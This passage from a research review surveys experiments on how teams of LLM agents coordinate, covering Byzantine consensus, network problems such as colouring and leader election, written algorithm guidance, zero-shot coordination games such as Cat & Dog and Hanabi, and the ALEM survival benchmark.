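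The voting rule probably explains part of the stalling. If the Byzantine agents never vote to stop, a group with one of them needs votes from six of its eight honest members, and a group with three or four needs all eight, so one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going even if everyone holds the same number. Textbook algorithms for agents that act in step avoid this by running for a fixed number of rounds and then deciding. Anand and Pappas also fixed the number of rounds, and groups of 15 agents using their much smaller model reached agreement in 60% to 90% of runs without Byzantine agents. The two games differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but an unaided group's success clearly depends on more than the strength of the model.

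### Colouring, matching and choosing a leader

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, moved beyond agreement with five standard problems on networks where each agent can message only its neighbours:

- *Colouring.* Each agent picks a group, and neighbours must end up in different groups. The number of groups is one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so a solution always exists.
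- *Matching.* Agents pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain.
- *Vertex cover.* Some agents become coordinators, so that every link has a coordinator on at least one end and no coordinator is superfluous.
- *Leader election.* Exactly one agent claims to be the leader.
- *Consensus.* All agents answer 0 or all answer 1.

The agents got no strategy, only the problem, the names of their neighbours and a fixed number of rounds. For leader election and consensus there was time for a message to cross the whole network and back. A run counted as solved only if the entire network got it right. Averaged over networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents, the shares of solved runs for five of the ten models were:

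| Model | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader election | Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

The near-perfect consensus scores are compatible with the failures on the integer game, because the consensus task had no Byzantine agents, only two possible values, and no validity condition. Copies of a model that all favour the answer 1 could therefore succeed without reading any messages. A shared preference does not help in colouring, where neighbours have to make different choices. Leader election also requires one agent to differ from the rest, but every agent has a unique name, so a rule such as "the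 alphabetically first one leads" works once every agent has learned the names.

Scores generally fell as networks grew. Grötschla and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of up to 100 agents, and it solved almost nothing at the largest size. Some of this decline is arithmetic, because the group succeeds only if every agent is right. If each agent independently did its part correctly 97% of the time, a group of 100 would succeed in only about 5% of runs. The drop therefore doesn't show that individual agents do worse in larger networks, although the distinction may not matter to someone who needs the whole network to be right.

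The transcripts include a vertex-cover run in which four o4-mini agents could all message each other. Three of them had worked this out and agreed that there should be three coordinators. In the last round the fourth, called Jeremy, announced that the network was a star with himself at the centre and proposed that he be the only coordinator. Two agents believed him and one did not, so the result was no longer a cover. Jeremy was honest, but his false claim caused the kind of failure that the theory attributes to a Byzantine agent.

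In a matching run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, two neighbouring agents, Kyle and Dorothy, turned each other down because each expected to pair with someone else. Neither of those pairings worked out, but Kyle and Dorothy never asked each other again, and both finished without a partner. Coded matching algorithms avoid this by keeping an agent available until both partners have confirmed.

### Newer models

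The models in the table all date from the first half of 2025, and there seem to be no published *AgentsNet* scores for the strongest models of 2026. Related studies only partly make up for this gap.

Reasoning ability clearly matters. In *LoopBench* (2025), agents arranged in rings of 3, 5 or 11 had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours' colours. Identical agents that follow the same deterministic rule from the same starting point will always make the same choice, so something has to break the symmetry. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 55% to 72% on the benchmark's proximity measure, while the small GPT-4.1 Nano stayed near 0%. The prompt template sets the temperature at 1.0, which introduces random differences between agents. These can help break the symmetry, as randomness does in textbook algorithms, but they were evidently not enough for the smaller model.

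A better model doesn't remove the effect of the communication network. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) kept the language model fixed and changed who could message whom. In large groups, success ranged from above 90% with a suitable network to below 30% with a mismatched one. *Silo-Bench* (2026), which splits the information for a computation among the agents, also found problems at scale. Its agents sent plenty of messages but often failed to combine what they had learned, and groups of more than 50 never solved the hardest tasks. *Silo-Bench* ran each configuration only once, so its totals are more reliable than any single result.

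The programming experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues used the most recent models and compared LLM teams with Amdahl's limit on parallel speedup. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall on highly parallel jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own was not significantly below the limit. In this experiment, however, the agents received their jobs in advance, so they had little to coordinate. When agents had to choose their own jobs, the teams had problems familiar from distributed computing, such as conflicting changes to shared work and time lost to communication. These findings from distributed computing therefore hold even for fairly recent models.

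### Giving agents the algorithm in words

LLM agents often know the relevant algorithms. In one of the colouring transcripts, an o4-mini agent called Henry opened with "PRIORITY: 42" and asked for its neighbours' numbers. Its private reasoning described a standard technique in which agents choose colours in order of priority. At least one neighbour worked out what Henry meant, but several agents later abandoned the choices they had announced. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini, when asked for a consensus protocol, recalled FloodSet, in which agents pass on every value they have seen and then apply the same decision rule. The models had no ready solution to recall for atomic commit, where agents must all carry out a transaction or all cancel it, and their first attempts often failed.

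Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tested whether agents just need to be given the procedure. They used 15 networks of 16 agents and the same message-passing software as Grötschla and colleagues. The guidance ranged from none to complete pseudocode, an informal program written for a reader. Some agents received only the main procedure and others only its helper functions, either in pseudocode or in ordinary words. Rachmut and colleagues also ran the algorithm as Python code, without a language model.

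For the easier tasks the algorithm was a local search rule, in which an agent commits once its higher-priority neighbours have chosen. The error is the logarithm of one plus the squared number of faults, so a run with three faults scores ln(10), or about 2.3. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the three models, with standard errors, were:

| What the agents received | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
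| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 1.99 ± 0.43 | 1.03 ± 0.34 | 2.74 ± 0.44 |
| Helper functions in words | 0.55 ± 0.26 | 0.78 ± 0.31 | 2.21 ± 0.34 |
| Helper functions in pseudocode | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.80 ± 0.30 | 3.03 ± 0.40 |
| Main procedure in pseudocode | 1.05 ± 0.33 | 1.85 ± 0.46 | 2.34 ± 0.38 |
| Complete pseudocode | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 2.61 ± 0.49 | 3.48 ± 0.25 |
| The algorithm run as code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

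The last two rows are the closest thing in this literature to a matched test of an algorithm. The code and the language models ran on the same networks for the same number of rounds, and the language models were given the complete pseudocode. The code solved every instance, while the language models made mistakes on all three tasks. On matching, Gemini did noticeably worse with the pseudocode than with no guidance.

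Rachmut and colleagues conclude that partial guidance works best. The improvement is clear for colouring, but for matching and vertex cover, the gains from the best kind of guidance are about as large as the standard errors, and choosing the best of four kinds after seeing the results makes some gain likely by chance. Guidance generally helped Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters but made little difference to Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

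The harder versions of the tasks were to find a colouring with only three colours, the largest possible matching and the smallest possible cover. For these, Rachmut and colleagues also tried a global search, which goes through the agents one at a time and undoes earlier choices when it gets stuck. Guidance based on this search had mixed effects. On the smallest-cover task, complete pseudocode cut Gemini's error from 2.90 to 1.54, but describing the helper functions in words raised it to 4.23.

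Some Gemini groups also beat the coded global search, because the search finds the best answer only if it runs to the end, and the experiment stopped it after the same small number of rounds that the LLM agents had. Sixteen agents with three colours have about 43 million possible colourings, so an exhaustive search may need far longer. Coded algorithms lose their guarantees when their conditions aren't met, and a language model's rough judgement can then work better.

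### Which guarantees survive in a wrapper

These results can be read as showing that a classical algorithm transfers if it runs as a wrapper around LLM agents, but that its guarantee does not extend to agents that only have a prompt. The second claim is well supported for the models tested. Unaided groups failed on problems for which a suitable algorithm exists, and in the experiment by Rachmut and colleagues they failed even when given the algorithm in writing. Groups sometimes succeeded, as the consensus scores in small networks show, but the theorems don't guarantee those successes.

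A wrapper usually contains only part of an algorithm, so it may not keep the algorithm's full guarantee. The theorem about trimming covers agents that trim and then update by a fixed formula. Anand and Pappas kept the trimming but replaced the formula with a language model, so the proof of agreement no longer applied to their filtered groups, and one filtered run failed. As long as no more than B agents are Byzantine, trimming still guarantees that every value an honest agent receives lies within the honest range, but the agent could propose a value outside it. A designer could restore the full guarantee by having code do the averaging as well, but then the language model would contribute only its starting value.

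That trade-off might be worthwhile if the starting value is what the model is needed for, such as an estimate or an answer to a question. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies the classical approach to groups that work on questions with checkable answers. It criticises earlier methods that weight each agent by its stated confidence, since a Byzantine agent can misreport its confidence too. It instead combines a rule for handling neighbours' answers with a network designed to limit Byzantine influence, and derives conditions under which the honest agents can contain that influence.

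Trimming requires proposals that can be sorted from lowest to highest, as numbers can. Three competing plans for a software project have no such order, so someone would first have to decide what makes one plan an outlier. Anand and Pappas name agreement on plans and structured decisions as the next step for their method.

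## Tests in games from reinforcement-learning research

Distributed-computing algorithms work because every honest agent follows a procedure that someone chose beforehand. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), agents learn their procedures through training, and separate training runs can produce different ones. LLM agents from different developers face much the same problem when they interact, so the games that researchers built to study it are a natural way to test whether simulation results hold for LLM agents.

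### Why agents trained together fail with strangers

In the most common family of MARL methods, as Amato describes it, agents train together with shared information and then act separately. Suppose that early in training on Cat & Dog, Alice happens to turn the light on slightly more often for a cat. Bob then scores a little higher by guessing "cat" when the light is on, which gives Alice a reason to use the light that way more often. The pair soon scores 10 every time. Another training run may settle on the opposite convention after an equally small accident. In both runs, the agents never train with a partner that uses the other convention.

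In the card game Hanabi, an agent trained in self-play can score far lower with unfamiliar partners than with a copy of itself. Players cooperate to stack cards in order, for up to 25 points, but each player sees only the other players' cards and has to rely on a limited supply of hints about their own. In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) tested the Simplified Action Decoder, which was trained in self-play. It averaged 23.66 points with a copy of itself, but 11.33 and 8.00 with two versions of an agent trained by another method. Each average covers only three games, but the drop is far too large to be explained by the luck of the deal.

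Two remedies change how agents train:

- *Other-play* randomly relabels the game for one partner, using only changes that leave the game's structure intact. In Cat & Dog this means swapping "cat" and "dog" in Bob's convention half the time. Signalling then earns 0 on average, so the agents learn to remove the wall for the sure 5.
- *Off-belief learning* trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as though the partner had chosen them at random. The light then tells Bob nothing, a guess is worth 0 on average, and he bails for 0.5. With such a partner, Alice gets 0.5 for signalling, 1 for bailing and 5 for removing the wall.

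Other-play requires knowledge of which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Off-belief learning doesn't require this, but its agents ignore even useful conventions that form during play. Both are general learning rules that developers can agree on without knowing which game their agents will play. Zero-shot coordination allows developers to agree on such rules in advance, but not on the policies themselves. Hayler and colleagues report that the best current methods score above 24 in Hanabi.

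In this research, self-play scores overstated how well agents do with strangers. Researchers can test whether the same is true of LLM agents, and whether having developers agree on a general rule helps those agents work with strangers.

### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues chose small games because a failure in full Hanabi could come from poor memory or planning as easily as from poor coordination. Besides Cat & Dog, their main set contains:

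- *Ad Hoc Conventions*, which is ten rounds of a similar signalling game. Revealing the answer every time earns 50, while a pair that shares a convention can earn up to 100.
- *Ad Hoc Conventions with permuted signals*, in which Alice presses a button without seeing which signal it sends to Bob, so the pair has to learn the code as it plays.
- *Tiny Hanabi*, in which each player holds a card and the first player's move can reveal it. One plan always earns 10, and a safe plan earns 8.
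- *Tiny Hanabi Fixed*, which changes the payoffs so that two incompatible plans both earn 10.
- *Narrow Tunnel*, in which two agents swap ends through a gap that fits only one. A 2024 video shows two Waymo cars hesitating at such a gap, each trying to let the other through.
- *Brittle Bridge*, which collapses, at a cost of 1,000, if both agents stay on it for more than one turn in a row.
- *Permuted Levers*, in which two agents try to pick the same one of five levers over ten rounds, with each seeing the levers numbered differently.
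- *Matrix Game*, in which one agent picks a row and the other a column of a large payoff table.

The code agents, which write one program for the whole game, used GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The text agents, which receive a new prompt for every move, used GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast in all nine games, and more models in Cat & Dog. The agents were told in their prompts that independently made partners would play the other role, and were asked for policies that would do well with those partners. Agents trained through self-play are never told this.

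Code agents still showed the gap that MARL research predicts. These are the average scores across the five models in the games with a safe option:

| Game | Program with itself | Programs from different models | Safe option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat & Dog | 9.75 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | 73.4 | 51.2 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 6.48 | 8 |
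| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 8 |

In three of the five games, the programs would have done much better with unfamiliar partners by playing safe. Results were less uniform in four of the five games. Scores in Narrow Tunnel fell from −11.5 to −21.8 when the partner was a different model's program, but scores in Matrix Game barely changed. In Brittle Bridge, many programs by Claude and DeepSeek did badly even when paired with themselves, so a self-play score in that game doesn't represent a working convention that an unfamiliar partner could disrupt.

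### When a signal is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice means it, and assume that he always guesses. Signalling then earns, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Removing the wall earns 5, so signalling is the better choice for Alice only if p is above 0.75. (The 85% given earlier is the equivalent threshold when both players' conventions vary, because if 85% of the pool uses one convention, two random members match about 75% of the time.) By the time Bob sees the light, it is too late to remove the wall, so he does better to guess than to bail whenever p is above 0.525. If p is between 0.525 and 0.75, Alice does better not to signal, but Bob should still guess if she does.

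The code agents' results give a rough estimate of p. Nearly all the programs must have signalled, since they averaged 9.75 in self-play and removing the wall can't earn more than 5. The average of −0.51 between models then corresponds to a p of about 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The pretraining these models share did not give them a common convention for this game.

Several models had their own convention. When Hayler and colleagues paired independently written programs from the same model, Gemini's averaged 10 and GPT-5.2's 9.54, while Claude's averaged −7.5. With only three such pairs per model, Claude's score suggests only that it wrote programs with both conventions. Many programs relied on alphabetical order, but some paired the cat with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs the cat with "off". Alphabetical order also differs between languages,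 since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Some text agents also sent a signal that carried no information. When playing Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral 14B turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. Grok averaged −0.75 when paired with itself, about what blind guessing would earn. This is probably because a text agent sees only one animal at a time, so it can decide that a light is the natural signal for a cat in one game and for a dog in another without comparing the two decisions. A code agent has to write both cases into one program, which makes the conflict easy to notice.

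The models' written reasoning shows how two strong models can fail together. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither convention was better than the other, considered removing the wall, and then chose "light on means cat", hoping to earn 10. As Bob, GPT-5.2 called the opposite reading natural, reasoning that a light is a kind of warning and so means a dog, and didn't consider bailing. In both roles, the models seemed reluctant to accept a small, certain loss.

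Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did what the theory recommends. They removed the wall as Alice and bailed as Bob when they saw only a light.

### Changing the words but not the game

Renaming an action does not affect an agent that learns from numbers. Hayler and colleagues tested whether this also holds for LLM agents by changing the description of Cat & Dog while keeping the payoffs the same. In one version, the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of on and off. In another, the whole description was in German.

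The GPT models removed the wall more often when the lights were red and blue. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often, and Qwen3-14B bailed more, especially in German. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini kept sending signals that carried little information. The same change of wording improved some models' play and worsened others', so a good result under one description of a game is weak evidence of how a model will play it under another.

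In a third version, the agents were told that their partner was an identical copy of the same model. This should help, because if a model has a consistent idea of the natural signal, p is close to 1 with a copy, and signalling is better than removing the wall. The models did switch to signalling, but most had no consistent signal. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had removed the wall over 95% of the time, now did so only about half the time when they saw a dog.

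Copies of one model don't automatically share a plan when they reason from separate prompts, so a team of them may not coordinate without special effort.

### Stronger models and more reasoning

An obvious objection is that these failures belong to particular models and will disappear as models improve. Hayler and colleagues tested three newer models as Alice, prompting each 100 times from a fixed position at each level of reasoning effort. The share of cases in which the model removed the wall was:

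| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning affected Claude Opus 5 a lot and Grok 4.5 somewhat. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, even at high reasoning effort.

Hayler and colleagues report that smaller models played worse with more reasoning, because it more often led them to assume that a shared convention existed. GPT-5 mini's scores support the finding that play got worse, falling from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 give it little support, since each has a standard error of about 1. Some reasoning clearly helps, since Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think played much worse with it switched off.

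In a later round of cross-play, every game with Gemini 3.1 Pro as Alice scored exactly 5 with each of four partners, which is possible only if it removed the wall every time. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had been the most committed signaller in the study. There were only 20 of these games, but they give reason to doubt that failure at Cat & Dog is a fixed property of language models. However, Hayler and colleagues present their games as necessary but not sufficient tests of coordination, so success at Cat & Dog is a low bar.

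### Where LLM agents beat trained ones

Other-play treats two options as interchangeable whenever swapping them leaves the payoffs unchanged. Agents that read the options' names can use them to choose between such options, as happened in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. In this game, the first player has to reveal card 1 or card 2 by choosing action A or C. Independently written programs mostly paired A with 1 and C with 2, and they scored 9.53 on average even when different models had written them. Traditional zero-shot methods have no access to this ordering, so they choose the safe option, which scores 8.

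The same habit of following the alphabet did harm in the original Tiny Hanabi, where the only plan that always earns 10 is to play A with card 2 and C with card 1. Some programs chose their plan by the payoffs, while others matched actions to cards in alphabetical order. If the first player plays C with card 2 and the partner holds card 1, the pair gets nothing. Programs from different models averaged 6.48, less than the 8 they could have earned by playing safe. Names therefore help programs choose between equally good plans, but can do harm when one plan is better than the rest.

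Hayler and colleagues built another game around this conflict. One lever was worth 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different lever was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably followed the payoffs in this game and in a related signalling game. Pairs of different models often failed to match.

Text agents did very well at *Hint-Guess*, a game that rewards using hints the way people do. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and must point to it by showing a card from their own hand. In an invented example, the partner holds a red 1 and a blue 2, the target is the blue 2, and the hinter holds a red 1 and a green 3, with both hands visible. Showing the red 1 would point to the wrong card. A person would show the green 3, and the partner would reason that if the target were the red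 1, the hinter would have shown the matching red 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each paired with the others, won every game in three of four types of situation and 92% in the hardest type. Code agents did poorly because they tended to resort to sorting the cards or counting positions.

In the *trampoline–tiger* game, LLM agents also found a plan that widely used MARL methods usually miss. Alice sees whether Bob's lever would release a tiger or a trampoline and decides whether to jump. Bob sees only whether she jumped. A jump earns a reward only if there is a trampoline and Bob pulls the lever. The solution is for Alice to jump only when there is a trampoline, so that Bob knows to pull the lever when she jumps. Her jump is called a self-explaining deviation, an action that looks like a mistake but makes sense once the partner asks why a rational player would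 take it.

This plan is hard to find by trial and error because each half of it is useless alone. Alice gains nothing by jumping if Bob never pulls the lever, and Bob has no reason to pull it until Alice's jumps depend on what she sees. Two standard MARL algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, mostly settled on never jumping and never pulling. A program's author can read the rules and change both players' behaviour at once, as several of the LLMs did.

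### Agreeing on principles in words

Since LLM agents take instructions in ordinary language, developers could share a general rule as text instead of building it into training. Hayler and colleagues call such a text a *coordination-friendly definition*. Under their hand-written version, an agent must avoid any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. It must check whether an equivalent signalling convention could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two similar players could swap the roles it has assigned. These checks roughly follow the reasoning behind other-play.

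The checklist solved Cat & Dog for text agents. In the later round of cross-play, with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, all 16 combinations of Alice and Bob scored 5 in every game with the checklist and averaged about 3.3 without it. Worked examples of good coordination in three other games raised the average only to about 4.3, and with five games per combination, that gain could be due to chance.

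Results in the wider set of games were mixed. These are the self-play scores of the text agents, without and with the checklist:

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat & Dog | −0.75 → 5.00 | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | 95.8 → 50.0 | 82.7 → 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 → 8.22 | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 7.80 → 7.78 | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 → −15.9 | −13.0 → −13.7 |

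The checklist hurt performance most in Ad Hoc Conventions. The game lasts ten rounds, so partners can try a signal, see the result and use the same signal from then on. Agents with the checklist would not try a signal and took the safe payoff of 5 every round. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and point out that off-belief learning would have the same weakness. They consider under-coordination better than catastrophic failure, which seems right for a single meeting with a stranger but is less convincing for agents that will work together for hours.

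In Brittle Bridge, the checklist changed how Grok's games failed. The share of failed games rose from 14% to 30% because each agent now waited for the other to go first. The average score still improved greatly, because agents lose one point for each turn of waiting but 1,000 if the bridge collapses.

The checklist helped code agents less. In Cat & Dog, the average score for programs from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. In Ad Hoc Conventions it rose from 25.5 to 36.2, still below the 50 that the safe option would have earned. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed it fell from 9.53 to 7.10, because the checklist led programs away from the alphabetical convention that had worked well.

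Hayler and colleagues then used an automated search to find better wording. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the text, and Grok 4.1 Fast supplied the programs to be judged, which were written without access to the text. A separate critic model checked each finished program against the text and revised it where necessary. A version of the text survived only if no other version was at least as good in both training games, Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge, and better in one.

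The winning text is about a third as long as the checklist. It recommends actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and warns against actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Although the search used only code agents, the text improved Grok's play as a text agent more than the checklist did. Gains for pairs of different models were modest. For models other than Grok, programs written independently by the same model showed no gain.

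The strongest evidence for the method comes from Cat & Dog, but the checklist almost gives away the answer to that game by asking whether an equivalent convention could replace the current one. A written principle also works only if the developers on both sides adopt it, and a model may still apply it incorrectly. Other-play also requires both sides to adopt it, but it builds the principle into the trained policy. LLM agents have to work out what the principle implies in each game, and a cautious rule can easily produce a deadlock, as Grok's failures at Brittle Bridge show.

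### Overcooked and Hanabi

Agashe and colleagues compared LLM agents with trained ones in larger games, mainly using models from 2024. In *Overcooked*, two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. GPT-4-turbo, playing with a copy of itself, had the highest score on three of five kitchen layouts. Its results varied across the four layouts with legible comparisons. For example, it scored 160 on Counter Circuit, against 140 for the higher-scoring trained method, and 140 against 191 on Coordination Ring.

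Agashe and colleagues are too generous in saying that the LLM agents matched or outperformed trained ones across the layouts, given the result on Coordination Ring. The LLM agents also relied on the supporting code mentioned earlier, which broke tasks such as fetching an onion from a particular dispenser into individual steps. Even with this help, they were far too slow to play in real time.

GPT-4-turbo did much worse in Hanabi. It scored 13.3 out of 25, while three trained methods each scored about 24 in self-play. It scored only 4.3 without two extra steps, in which it interpreted its partner's last move and then checked its own choice for fatal errors. Agashe and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to what players have to infer. In Overcooked, players see the whole kitchen and can usually pick a sensible next job from that, while every hint in Hanabi requires a judgement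 about what the partner knows.

Judging by published scores, newer models have narrowed the Hanabi gap only a little. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Ramesh and colleagues whose strongest agents average around 15 points. Experienced people score above 20. The agents had software that worked out what the hints implied, and they kept their points after losing all their lives, whereas the usual rules would give them zero.

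Hayler and colleagues also ran a reduced Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. Text agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 points that a trained method achieves. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a red 1 that its partner, GPT-5.2, could play. The hint also applied to a yellow 1 that was no longer useful. GPT-5.2 assumed, as many human players do, that a partner hints only at cards worth playing. It played the older card, the yellow 1, and the game ended with a score of 0. Neither the checklist nor the shorter text improved scores in this game.

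### Why an earlier test found robust agents

Agashe and colleagues concluded that LLM agents, unlike self-play agents, are robust to unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, GPT-4-turbo scored 13.7 with itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with two agents trained by off-belief learning. The Simplified Action Decoder's scores had collapsed with the same two partners. This study and the one that found failures in Cat & Dog tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

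The partners are probably the most important difference. Off-belief learning produces agents whose hints don't rely on private conventions, so a new partner can take them at face value. In Overcooked, the partners imitated human players. Agashe and colleagues did not pair different language models, so they did not test whether two different models would rely on the same convention. The LLM agents' prompts included Hanabi conventions as well as the rules, which gave the agents some of the shared background that players lack in Cat & Dog.

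Robustness also meant that scores didn't fall from their self-play level. GPT-4-turbo scored only 13.7 of 25 with a copy of itself, so it had little skilled teamwork to lose with a new partner. The Simplified Action Decoder had far more. With the first of the two partners, it averaged 11.3 (standard error 4.0), which was not clearly below GPT-4-turbo's 15.0 (standard error 2.9) because each average came from only three games.

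In Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo's scores dropped with new partners on some layouts. On Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, it scored 180 when paired with itself but 120 or 80 with the imitation human, depending on its starting position. The drop makes "robust" a poor summary of the results, but it doesn't prove that the two failed to coordinate, because the 120 and 80 each come from a single game and the imitation human was a weaker cook.

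Together, the studies suggest that LLM agents can follow a partner whose actions are easy to interpret, but have trouble when both sides must pick the same arbitrary convention to succeed. Overcooked also gives an agent hundreds of chances to watch its partner and adjust, which a single round of Cat & Dog does not.

### A larger world with graded difficulty

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which a team of three agents explores, gathers materials, makes tools and fights. Some tasks need several agents to act on the same target in the same step. Others are handovers, which one agent starts and another must finish within a time limit. These requirements change every episode, so agents can't memorise them.

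The parameter α sets the difficulty of coordination without changing the map. At higher α, more tasks need the whole team and handovers have shorter time limits. Each agent also has a specialism, and an agent working outside its own succeeds with probability 1 − α. On Hard, where α is 0.9, such an agent succeeds in one attempt in ten.

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models without training, each in a team of copies. (They call this "zero-shot", but it isn't zero-shot coordination, because the partners are not strangers.) They also trained teams with four MARL methods in the same world. The trained agents received symbols instead of text and sent messages from a fixed list, so the comparison is closer than in Overcooked but still not fully matched. Scores are percentages of the maximum reward in each category:

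| Team | Coordination, Easy | Coordination, Hard | Other tasks, Hard | Total, Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.0 | 17.5 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.6 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Average of 13 LLMs | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Best MARL method, 100 million steps | 20.0 | 5.6 | 12.2 | 9.4 |
| Best MARL method, 1 billion steps | 22.0 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
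| Three people, one session | 28.3 | 18.9 | 24.4 | 22.1 |

The average total of about 6% is low, but no team came close to 100%. The three people, all benchmark authors, completed only 455 of a possible 10,000 steps on Hard before their time ran out. The trained agents are a better comparison, and on Hard the best language model matched a team trained for a billion steps.

A generally competent model can still coordinate poorly. GPT-5.4 was second only to Gemini among the language models on the other tasks, but on Hard it earned less than half as much coordination reward as the much smaller Gemma 4 26B. Its agents helped each other in small ways, trading more than any other model's agents, but did not manage the joint tasks.

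The trained agents' coordination scores fell as α rose, but the average language model scored the same at every level. Tessera and colleagues explain that most of the models coordinated too rarely for stricter requirements to lower their scores, so the difference may not mean that the finding fails to transfer. Testing whether difficulty affects LLM agents in the same way requires agents that can do the easy version of the task.

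The failures were concentrated in tasks that require agents to act simultaneously. In the strictest of these, where a solo attempt earns nothing, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward and the next-best language models 9%. Handovers were easier because they leave agents some time to react. Joint construction was hardest, since the team has to gather materials, make the right tools and meet at one site before it can build. Gemini earned 7% there, no other language model earned more than 2%, and the agents trained for a billion steps earned nothing. As in the trampoline game, agents learning by trial and error rarely find a plan that takes many steps and is rewarded only at the end, and a model with prior knowledge of how such games work has an advantage.

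That background knowledge doesn't extend to coordination. Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward on Hard when it received only the rules of Craftax, the game ALEM is based on. It earned 8.8% when it also received ALEM's coordination rules and cues about specific targets during play.

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the agents' equipment on Hard:

| Coordination reward | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
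| --- | --- | --- |
| Full equipment | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning reduced or off | 9.7 | 5.5 |

Messages mattered most here, and removing them had little effect on the other tasks. Gemini's messages dealt with timing more often than Gemma's (36% against 22%), which fits its lead on simultaneous actions. About two thirds of Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan, compared with a third of Gemma's. Gemma's notes mostly recorded facts that the next observation would repeat, which made them of little use for coordination.

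ALEM's closest test of coordination with strangers used six teams that mixed three models. All six earned less coordination reward than the average of their members' single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while five of the six did better on other tasks. The direction matches the earlier finding that agents coordinate worse in cross-play than in self-play. But differences in ability could also explain the drop. If a task needs all three agents, the weakest one limits the team, so a mixed team will fall below its members' average even if they understand each other perfectly.

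That explanation does not easily fit one team, which combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with two Gemma models. With Gemini as the warrior, the team scored 5.0, while a team made up of copies of the weakest of the three models scored 8.8. When the three models changed roles and Gemini became the miner, the score rose to 8.6. These figures are uncertain because each team played ten episodes, but they suggest that how roles are assigned can matter about as much as which models are used.

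## Experiments that vary what agents can see and say

Removing messages sharply lowered coordination in ALEM, as Dec-POMDP theory suggests. The theory also implies the stronger result that extra information can never lower the best score a team could achieve. Several experiments from 2026 test whether teams of LLM agents benefit from information as ideal teams would, by changing what the agents can see or say while keeping the task the same.

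### Why extra information should not hurt

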